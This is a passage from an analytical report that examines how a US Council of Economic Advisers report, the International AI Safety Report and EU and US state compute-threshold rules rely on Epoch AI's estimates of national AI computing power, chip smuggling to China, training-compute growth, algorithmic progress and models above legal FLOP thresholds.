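Another comparison avoids that problem and supports the third row. The market research firm IDC had estimated China's total computing power in 16-bit formats, and the dataset contained 20 percent of that total at the end of 2024. Chip production figures suggest that the dataset covered only about 9 to 13 percent of the world's computing power. If it contained 20 percent of China's computing power and 10 percent of the world's, China's true share of the world total was 7 or 8 percent, about half its share in the dataset.

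American companies also keep some information about their chips secret. The dataset included 43 percent of the H100s that Meta reported, none of Apple's, and less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Google had probably made at least 4 million TPUs, and it has little reason to announce where it puts them.

Pilz and colleagues call their national data "likely robust" because they checked it against other sources. But China was the only country for which they found an outside total, and that total, from IDC, includes computers too small for the dataset. The check gives some reason to think the dataset didn't badly understate China, but it doesn't confirm the 75 percent figure for the United States.

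### Location, ownership and use

Even a complete dataset would not settle what it means for a country to "have" computing power. Pilz and colleagues assigned clusters to countries by location and warned that location does not determine who owns a cluster or who can use it, so Haag went further than the data in using the word "controlling".

If the world had 100 units of computing power, 75 of them in the United States, and American companies owned those 75 plus 5 abroad, the American share would be 75 percent by location and 80 percent by ownership. If customers in other countries rented 25 of the units in the United States, and Americans used the other 50 plus the 5 American-owned units abroad, the American share by use would be 55 percent. A government planning its electricity supply needs the share by location. The share by use is the hardest to measure.

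The Council of Economic Advisers put the 74 percent figure in a section on adoption and usage, where it fits badly because American data centers serve much of the rest of the world. In the same section, the Council reports that the United States accounts for only 19 percent of ChatGPT's web traffic.

Comparisons of raw speed also ignore memory, so they understate how well Chinese companies can run trained models on their H20s. An H20 has about a seventh of an H100's raw computing power but can answer users' requests about as fast in some cases. For training, the comparisons may overstate what Chinese companies can do, because Chinese-designed chips have less mature software than Nvidia's and may fall short of their advertised speed as a result.

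### What the customs records show

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page that collects Epoch AI's work on national competition, the institute first released its chip import data on October 27, 2026. Analysts used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips ended up, instead of looking for clusters. By their estimate, 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself.

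According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable chip. The article adds that the American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, and that China received about 18 percent of the world's chips by number. China's share of chips is larger than its share of computing power because it relies more on slower chips. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its details should be treated with some caution, but the main shares it reports match Epoch AI's own.

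This is a useful check on the 74 percent figure because the two methods can go wrong in different ways. Customs records can include chips for clusters that companies never announce, but they can mislead when a chip passes through several countries or someone falsifies a form. However, both estimates come from the same institute and use its chip specifications, so they are less independent than estimates from separate organizations would be.

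The figures also cover different periods. The GPU cluster figure describes what was running by mid-2025, while most of the chips delivered since 2022 arrived after the start of 2025. If the 72 percent figure covers deliveries through mid-2026, about a third of those chips probably arrived in the first half of that year, judging by the growth in chip sales. The American share was 78 percent in those six months, so it would have been about 69 percent in the earlier years. This rough calculation suggests that 74 percent was slightly too high when the Council published it, and that the American share has been rising since.

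For China, the gap between 14 and 10 percent is larger in relative terms. Part of it may reflect a real fall in China's share, since the world's stock of chips has grown very fast while export controls limited China's purchases. Part may also be an error in the older figure, because the comparison with IDC had already suggested that the dataset covered China better than the rest of the world. An official who used the older figure would probably have overestimated China's share, whereas the warnings about Chinese secrecy would lead one to expect an underestimate.

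### How many chips smugglers brought to China

Smuggling is the main reason to think that China's share could be higher. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

To reach this figure, the analysts first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted on their way to legitimate buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. They assumed that journalists and the authorities catch about a quarter of smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

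The other estimate is based on the black market inside China. It follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median was 700,000 chips.

The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but it results partly from the wide ranges of their inputs. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, and most of the allegations have not yet been proven in court. The assumed detection rate is an educated guess based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The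 analysts also combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the final interval. The narrower interval would be justified if the estimates had unrelated errors, but they use some of the same cases.

Trade statistics offer a more direct clue. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, because someone breaking export controls has a reason to hide a shipment when it leaves Malaysia but less reason to hide it when it enters China, where selling the chips isn't illegal.

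The pattern suggests smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods. If the missing servers cost about the same per unit of computing power as those in the Supermicro case, they held around 180,000 H100-equivalents. That would be more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling to China, but less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power.

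C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also found that restricted Nvidia chips reached China through Southeast Asia. It examined only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so it considers its total almost certainly too low. The finding supports the claim that the route exists but doesn't show how many chips took it.

Smuggling affects China's share much more than the American share. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. China's share would be 6 percent without any smuggled chips, 9 percent with the median estimate of smuggling, which is close to the result from customs records, and 14 percent with the top of the interval. The 14 percent figure matches the one in the Federal Reserve note, but it assumes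 that more than half of China's computing power was smuggled.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. The smuggling estimate leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch AI published the estimate in April 2026. An official who wants to know how much computing power Chinese developers can use would have to add both the smuggled chips and the rented computing power to the Chinese total.

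### What else the Council took from Epoch AI

The national shares are a small part of what the Council of Economic Advisers took from Epoch AI. Of the 14 charts in its report, eight credit the institute and five credit nobody else:

| Subject of the chart | Sources credited |
|---|---|
| Training compute of AI models | Epoch AI |
| Cloud cost of training | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's past revenue growth compared with other companies' | Epoch AI |
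| OpenAI's projected revenue growth compared with other companies' | Epoch AI |
| National shares of GPU cluster performance | Epoch AI |
| Revenue of three AI developers | Epoch AI and four news outlets |
| Number of large AI systems by country | Epoch AI and Our World in Data |
| Hardware used to train Chinese models | Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress |

The count of large AI systems probably belongs with the first five, since Our World in Data reuses Epoch AI's data. But a credit to Epoch AI alone doesn't always mean that Epoch AI measured something. The revenue projections came from OpenAI and reached the public through the news site The Information. Epoch AI compared them with the histories of companies such as Google and Nvidia.

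Epoch AI is also the only source for several statements in the text, including those on the fourfold annual growth in training compute, the cost of training Grok 4, and the 9- to 900-fold annual fall in the price of using a model. The Council doesn't mention how uncertain the Grok 4 estimate is. It attributes the wide range in price declines to differences between models, although they vary "across tasks" according to the title of the Epoch AI analysis it cites.

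The Council treats revenue much as it treats the 74 percent figure. It says in the text that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each more than tripled their annualized revenue, but explains in a note under the chart that the Google DeepMind figures are estimates based on app usage and web traffic. A reader who skips the note may assume that all three companies' figures come from company accounts.

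In another case, the Council seems to have misread the data. It says that the United States had 154 AI systems "of size about equal to GPT-3", out of 331 worldwide. The chart counts every system trained on more than 10^23 FLOP, so it includes models like Grok 4, which used over a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3. The American share is 47 percent either way, but it is weak evidence of who has the largest models.

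The Council also says that training compute has grown more than a billionfold since 2012, but the rate it gives, fourfold a year, would produce only about a hundred-millionfold increase by mid-2025. Both figures may be right, because the annual rate describes notable models in general and the billionfold increase appears to compare the largest ones. The Council doesn't explain the difference.

The claim that almost all Chinese models were trained on American hardware is harder to assess, because it can only cover models whose hardware outsiders know. Chinese developers with smuggled chips have good reason not to name them, so if anything the claim would understate the share of models trained on American hardware. Hiding the use of Huawei's chips would have the opposite effect, but Chinese developers have less reason to do that.

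Epoch AI is the only source the Council cites for how much computing power each country has, but much of the Council's argument for American leadership relies on other sources. The figures for private investment in 2024, $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, come from Stanford HAI and the data company Quid. The Census Bureau supplied the data on how many American firms use AI, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured the length of the tasks that models can complete.

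## The International AI Safety Report and the projection of AI progress to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing governments have to a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and most of its figures on the growth of AI's inputs come from Epoch AI. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in one place that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that the current trend implies about 3,000-fold growth. Epoch AI's study of power, chips and data supports an intermediate figure of about 400 times the training compute of Grok 4.

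### What the report is

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that governments held at Bletchley Park, in the UK, in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organizations, including the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated members of an advisory panel, which commented on drafts, but the writers decided the final text. The report summarizes existing research and makes no policy recommendations. This edition covers only risks from the most capable general-purpose systems and leaves wider concerns, such as bias and privacy, to others, including the UN's scientific panel on AI.

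An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. The leaders of the International AI Safety Report acknowledged this in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, and announced the first of a series of shorter updates between editions.

The section "Capabilities by 2030" describes for policymakers how far AI might advance by then. It attributes progress to compute, better algorithms and data, gives a growth rate for each, and discusses what could slow that growth.

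### Which figures come from Epoch AI

All three growth rates come from Epoch AI's work. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the rate for algorithms, and seven of its nine authors worked at Epoch AI. Many of the section's figures on what AI can do and how people will use it come from METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters.

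| Quantity | Figure in the Safety Report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 5x a year | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency of training methods | 2–6x a year | Ho and colleagues |
| Size of training datasets | 2.5x a year | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Cost of compute for a frontier training run | About $500 million now, $1–10 billion next | Epoch AI |
| Revenue of AI companies | Chart from 2023 onward | Epoch AI |
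| Share of AI chips that one company owns | 10–40% | Epoch AI |
| Length of software tasks AI can complete | Doubles every seven months | METR |
| AI's share of US electricity use by the end of 2030 | 7.4% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The report omits important qualifications from some of these figures. The $500 million figure for "current" training runs appears to come mainly from Epoch AI's uncertain estimate for a single model, Grok 4. Bengio and colleagues also write that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, but the Epoch AI analysis they cite covers only OpenAI in 2024. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that large developers have used 60 to 80 percent of their compute to run models for users.

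The report's figure for the stock of high-quality public text, about 10^13 tokens, looks like a mistake. The report cites the 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues, but that paper's estimate is 30 times higher. The report's figure is close to the 2022 estimate that Epoch AI had abandoned. Bengio and colleagues add that training datasets are "approaching this limit", although Meta's dataset for Llama 3.1 had already passed it in 2024.

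### Whether power, chips, data and latency allow it

The claim that compute can keep growing until 2030 rests mainly on Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024. The analysts asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. That would lead to training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, or 10,000 times GPT-4's. They estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

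| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Limited by delays between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

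Power is the tightest constraint. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger than the one for Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit number formats to double that again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

To estimate supply, the analysts started from about 40 GW of data center capacity in the United States. Growing 15 percent a year, it would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. They guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of that and use 80 percent of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run.

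So the largest company would have enough power, but not by much. If total capacity grew by 12 percent a year instead of 15, and ordinary computing still needed 60 GW, the company would have only 5 GW. The analysts' range of 2 to 45 GW reflects this sensitivity. They also thought power was easier to expand than chip production, because suppliers can build gas or solar plants within three to five years.

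The range for data is wide because usable compute grows with the square of the amount of text. A 50-fold range in tokens therefore becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in compute. Much of the uncertainty is about how useful images and video will be for training.

Latency is a more distant limit. A model processes text one layer at a time, and chips that share the work on a layer have to exchange results before the next layer can start. Adding chips doesn't remove this delay. Developers can compensate by processing more text in parallel, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less.

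The study is about what is technically possible. It leaves open whether anyone will pay for a training run whose chips and data centers would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Epoch AI returned to that question in September 2025 in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The report projects training runs of about 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 times those of the leading models at the time, on hardware worth about $200 billion. It argues that investors could justify this spending because AI developers' revenue had been growing about threefold a year and at that rate would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend could break, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, and AI taking over much of AI research.

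One objection is that companies will need their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI replies that training and serving can partly replace each other, since a better-trained model needs less computation to give an equally good answer. A company that would have used 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving might get the same results with 10 units for each. That would save about 80 percent of its compute, which gives it good reason to keep the two roughly in balance. The argument is sound as long as extra training keeps reducing serving compute at this rate, but the analysts can't say how far that pattern extends.

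Others expect slower growth. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's total compute will grow 3.4-fold a year until December 2027, combining 2.25-fold growth in the world's supply with a 1.5-fold increase in the company's share. It also projects that companies will shift compute away from pre-training. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a later slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. It estimates that repeating the scaling of the six or so years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years.

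### 125-fold or 3,000-fold

The 3,000-fold figure in the Safety Report is Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year continued for five years (5^5 is 3,125), and the report cites Epoch AI for it. The summary box at the start of the section gives a 125-fold figure without a citation, which equals three years of the same growth (5^3). The discrepancy may be due to counting the years differently or to the numbers coming from different drafts.

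The difference matters because only the smaller number comes with the assurance that growth won't run into "hard limits". The starting points also differ between projections, so it helps to convert them all to FLOP:

| Projection | Increase | Starting point | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 10,000x | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Epoch AI's 2025 report | 1,000x | Leading models of 2025, about 10^26 | 10^29 |
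| Safety Report, summary box | 125x | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^28 |
| Safety Report, main text | 3,000x | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^30 |

The last two rows assume that "today" means Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's data when the report came out. In that case, a 3,000-fold increase would reach more than seven times the level that the 2024 study found likely to be feasible. This is still possible, since it falls within the upper part of the study's ranges for power and chips. But the study tested fourfold annual growth, and Bengio and colleagues combined its conclusion with fivefold annual growth.

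The 2025 report includes an Epoch AI estimate that a frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing power while it lasted. Epoch AI also estimated that the world total would grow 2.3-fold a year. If runs stay the same length and their compute grows fourfold a year, one run will need about 30 percent of the world total by early 2030. If their compute grows fivefold a year, one run will need about 80 percent, which no company is likely to get.

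An official who wants a single number should probably use an increase of about 400-fold, which is 2 × 10^29 divided by Grok 4's total. The study's range for power alone allows an increase of 40- to 4,000-fold.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. A method that needs half as much compute is twice as efficient. To estimate how fast this efficiency had grown, Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result measured how well a model predicted the next piece of text in one of three standard test sets.

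They started from a known relationship, in which a model's prediction error falls as its parameters and training data grow. Then they assumed that progress in algorithms works as if it multiplied both:

Prediction error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters = actual parameters × e^(annual rate × years)

Effective data grow in the same way, at their own rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the constants and the rates to the 231 models and estimated that algorithms halved the compute needed for a given error every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold.

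The "2–6x" in the Safety Report is therefore the uncertainty around a single estimate of roughly threefold. The report explains this near the end of the section, but its summary box gives only the range, as a projection. The report also mistakenly understates what fast progress would mean. It says that at the upper bound, developers could get the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Four years of sixfold annual gains would actually reduce the compute needed about 1,300-fold. A 10- to 100-fold reduction would result from annual gains of 1.8- to 3.2-fold, roughly the lower half of the range.

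Even the 2–6x range is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the chosen equation is the right one. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave almost the same central estimate, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to between 1.6- and 256-fold a year. The top of that interval is implausible, but it shows how little the data can rule out. One reason is that developers adopted better algorithms and larger computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

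The estimate also leaves out post-training, the source of many recent gains, and its data end before the first reasoning models. It can't be used to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. By the same analysis, more compute and data contributed more than algorithms did, accounting for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance.

A more basic criticism is that there may be no steady annual rate to estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compare old and new methods. At a very small scale, around 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold over the LSTM, an older type of network. The gains were much larger at the scale developers used in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of those gains came from switching from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's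 language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about 20 percent of the gains to the transformer.

If the experiments are right, algorithmic progress comes in rare jumps, and a developer needs a lot of compute to benefit fully from them. A regulator might then be wrong to expect small developers to catch up through threefold efficiency gains each year, or to expect the next five years to resemble the average of the last ten. Ho and colleagues acknowledged part of this. They warned that gains may depend on scale and noted that they had never directly observed compute savings as large as the 22,000-fold their trend implied for 2014 to 2023.

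Uncertainty about algorithms affects the projection more than the confusion between 125 and 3,000 does. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, "effective" compute would grow 10- to 30-fold a year. Over five years, it would grow by a factor of 100,000 at the low end and about 24 million at the high end. The high end is about 240 times the low end, whereas 3,000 is 24 times 125.

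### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks show what a model can do, which effective compute does not, but each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Good models soon get nearly everything right on an easy benchmark, and weak models get nearly everything wrong on a hard one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to combine benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

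The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. A standard version of the formula is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. Suppose model A scores 80 percent on an easy benchmark, model B scores 30 percent on a hard one, and they have no test in common. If model C scores 95 percent on the easy benchmark and 30 percent on the hard one, B is probably about as capable as C, and both are ahead of A. With many models and benchmarks, such links connect models released years apart. The resulting ability estimates rise in a roughly straight line over time, although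 the method uses no information about dates or compute.

The Index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses the Index to audit academic evaluations of AI. A model with 160 points is better than GPT-5, but the number doesn't show which tasks it can do. METR's measure does, because it expresses ability as the length of a task. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), leaving the scale without an outside meaning lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

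*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the Index with one built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. This suggests that the choice of benchmarks doesn't matter much. The correlation can't show whether benchmarks reflect useful work, because both indexes consist of benchmark scores.

A single scale is especially useful for measuring how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the best closed ones. An analyst takes the score of the best open model and looks up when a closed model first reached it:

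Lag = date the open model reached the score − date a closed model first reached it

The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about 14 months before GPT-5, so the 20-point gap between them works out to roughly 1.5 points a month. At that pace, an open model that scores 6 points lower would be about four months behind. Governments care about this lag because they can use it to estimate how long they have before a dangerous capability becomes available to anyone with enough hardware.

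But an estimated lag of a few months is sensitive to small errors in scores. If an open model's score is 3 points too high, the lag looks two months shorter than it is. That could easily happen when developers tune their models to popular benchmarks. The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tuning can raise scores without making models more useful. The average lag can also be misleading for a particular risk, because an open model may be close behind in mathematics and far behind in another area.

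### How many independent sources there are

The section on 2030 introduces 89 new references, and 20 of them are publications or databases from Epoch AI, including the study by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI also supplied two of the section's three charts. It is effectively the only source for the growth of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency.

The OECD's scenarios are only partly independent of Epoch AI's work. Hobbs and colleagues describe four paths to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce them. For the inputs to AI, the OECD team relied on Epoch AI's trend data, its 2024 scaling study and the paper by Ho and colleagues. They also reproduced the scaling study's chart of constraints. They added a wider review of research and interviews with experts, who had little confidence that anyone could predict progress. The team considered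 all four paths plausible and gave no probabilities.

The evidence on capabilities comes from more varied sources. METR's trend in task length doesn't depend on estimates of training compute, so it would hold even if Epoch AI's figures were badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys are also separate from Epoch AI's work, although many of the experts surveyed have probably seen Epoch AI's charts.

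Epoch AI's staff also helped produce the Safety Report. Anson Ho, joint first author of the algorithmic progress study, was one of its writers. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's chief executive, and his colleague Jean-Stanislas Denain were among the informal reviewers. The report lists all three but doesn't identify who wrote which section, so readers can't tell whether Ho helped assess his own research. Reports of this kind normally recruit leading experts, and Ho was one of more than 30 writers. The greater problem is that the other reviewers had no second dataset to check the numbers against. Apparently nobody caught the slips in arithmetic either, although the reviewers could have done so without a second dataset.

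### How the projections compare with 2026

The physical inputs have grown at least as fast as Epoch AI expected in 2024. In its scaling study, Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and that new chips would be faster, so computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also thought that sites of 1 to 5 GW would probably be possible by 2030, and Amazon's New Carlisle data center passed 1 GW in 2026.

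Power for AI has almost certainly grown faster than the study projected. The study started from 3 GW of AI data centers in North America at the end of 2023 and projected growth of 47 percent a year, which would give about 9 GW by late 2026. The sites in Epoch AI's tracker already have 15.1 GW of IT power. Some of them are outside North America, but the tracker also misses many other sites.

Fourfold annual growth in training compute, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, leads to a training run of about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has enough hardware to supply that in 90 days at 40 percent utilization in BF16. Growth at this rate was therefore feasible, but it has not been shown to have happened, because no training run larger than Grok 4's is publicly known.

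Spending suggests that developers are still scaling up in some form. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals cover research and serving customers as well as large training runs, and the share spent on serving customers may be growing. In May 2026, the institute's analysts found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The argument for a stable balance between training and serving is most likely to fail under these conditions.

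The assumption about market share now looks too generous for the near term. The scaling study assumed that one company could put 10 to 40 percent of the available chips into a single run, which the Safety Report restated as the share of chips that one company would own. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, for all purposes. One of them would have to increase its share severalfold by 2030 to carry out the run described in the study.

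AI capabilities have kept rising, so the OECD's scenario of a stall after 2025 already looks wrong. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models improved by 1.16 standard deviations a year between March 2024 and October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Epoch AI had presented its benchmark-based forecasts as a minimum, because they cover only tasks on which AI is already improving. It gave proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without human help as an example of a task that scaling had barely helped with, but AI systems did that within about a year.

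## Legal thresholds based on training compute

The European Union and three American states use training compute thresholds to decide which AI developers have extra legal duties. Epoch AI counts the models above these thresholds, and people debating whether to raise them use its forecasts. There is much less evidence that its data influenced where lawmakers first set the thresholds.

A legal threshold set in FLOP depends on estimates, because no meter records the total used to train a model. Developers have the best information, so the EU's AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. But a regulator without its own estimates can't tell whether a developer has failed to report a model. Lawmakers also need estimates before they choose a threshold, so that they know roughly how many models it will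 cover.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), suggests ways to check developers' figures. Epoch AI's chief executive, Jaime Sevilla, is one of its four authors. The study proposes that developers report two totals, one based on the hardware and one on counting operations, so that a large gap would reveal a problem. To find undeclared training runs, it suggests identity checks on cloud customers, protection for whistleblowers, a database of large clusters, and estimates from benchmark scores. Epoch AI already produces the last two.

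Even with perfect records, two honest calculations of the same model's training compute can fall on different sides of a threshold, depending on what the developer counts. An explanatory passage in the Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count toward the total. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, because developers can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote it. They would also leave out failed experiments. For a model made by combining ten others, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, they would by default count 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, although they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

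### The main thresholds

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Indicates a "general-purpose" model | Published July 2025, not binding |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk" | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Defines a "frontier model" | Enacted |
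| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Same definition | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Same definition, nationwide | Draft |

The EU has two thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate either language or images or video from text. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

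The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can apply these duties to a model below the threshold. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), but the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP at the end of August.

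The American threshold is ten times higher. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set it at 10^26, a level no model had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order, but states kept the threshold. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York had planned to exempt models whose compute cost less than $100 million, but in March 2026 it switched to California's wording.

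### How many models are above each threshold

The lowest threshold, the EU's 10^23 FLOP, is roughly the scale of GPT-3, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. Epoch AI counted 11 models above it in 2020 and 81 by 2024. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 by May 2025. Some of this increase may come from better searching, since Epoch AI began tracking these models systematically only in 2024. Fewer than half of the 324 were notable models, so a count of only notable models misses most of those above the threshold.

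In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models as above the 10^25 threshold. Its analysts had searched the top of the main leaderboards, the most-downloaded large models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and recent releases by companies with enough hardware. They also named 22 models that they couldn't rule out, though these were probably below the threshold.

Only nine of the 33 estimates are labelled "high-precision". Ten are speculative, and eight models have no number. The analysts included OpenAI's video model Sora, for instance, because users preferred its output to that of a Meta model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had plenty of hardware.

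Six of the estimates are within 20 percent of the threshold, so a small error could change a model's legal status. One is for Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Epoch AI based this estimate on the reported cost of training and a cloud provider's prices. Another is for Inflection-2.5, whose developer said it had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the figure to exactly 10^25 because the model performed better than its predecessor, which had used 10^25 FLOP. The Act applies only to models with *more* than 10^25, so even the adjusted figure doesn't settle whether it applies to Inflection-2.5.

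Only two models on the list were above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 joined them in July 2025. The estimates for GPT-4.5 discussed earlier fall on both sides of 10^26, so an outsider can't tell whether the model meets California's definition of a frontier model.

Epoch AI's count also differs from a legal register. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by further training V3, whereas the Commission treats a modified model as new if the changes used more than a third of the original compute. Epoch AI can count only publicly known models, but a model that a company never releases may still fall under the Act, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

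### How soon smaller developers reach a fixed threshold

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a fixed threshold soon covers models far behind them. Suppose that a smaller developer always uses the same fraction of the compute in the largest run. It reaches the threshold later than the leader by:

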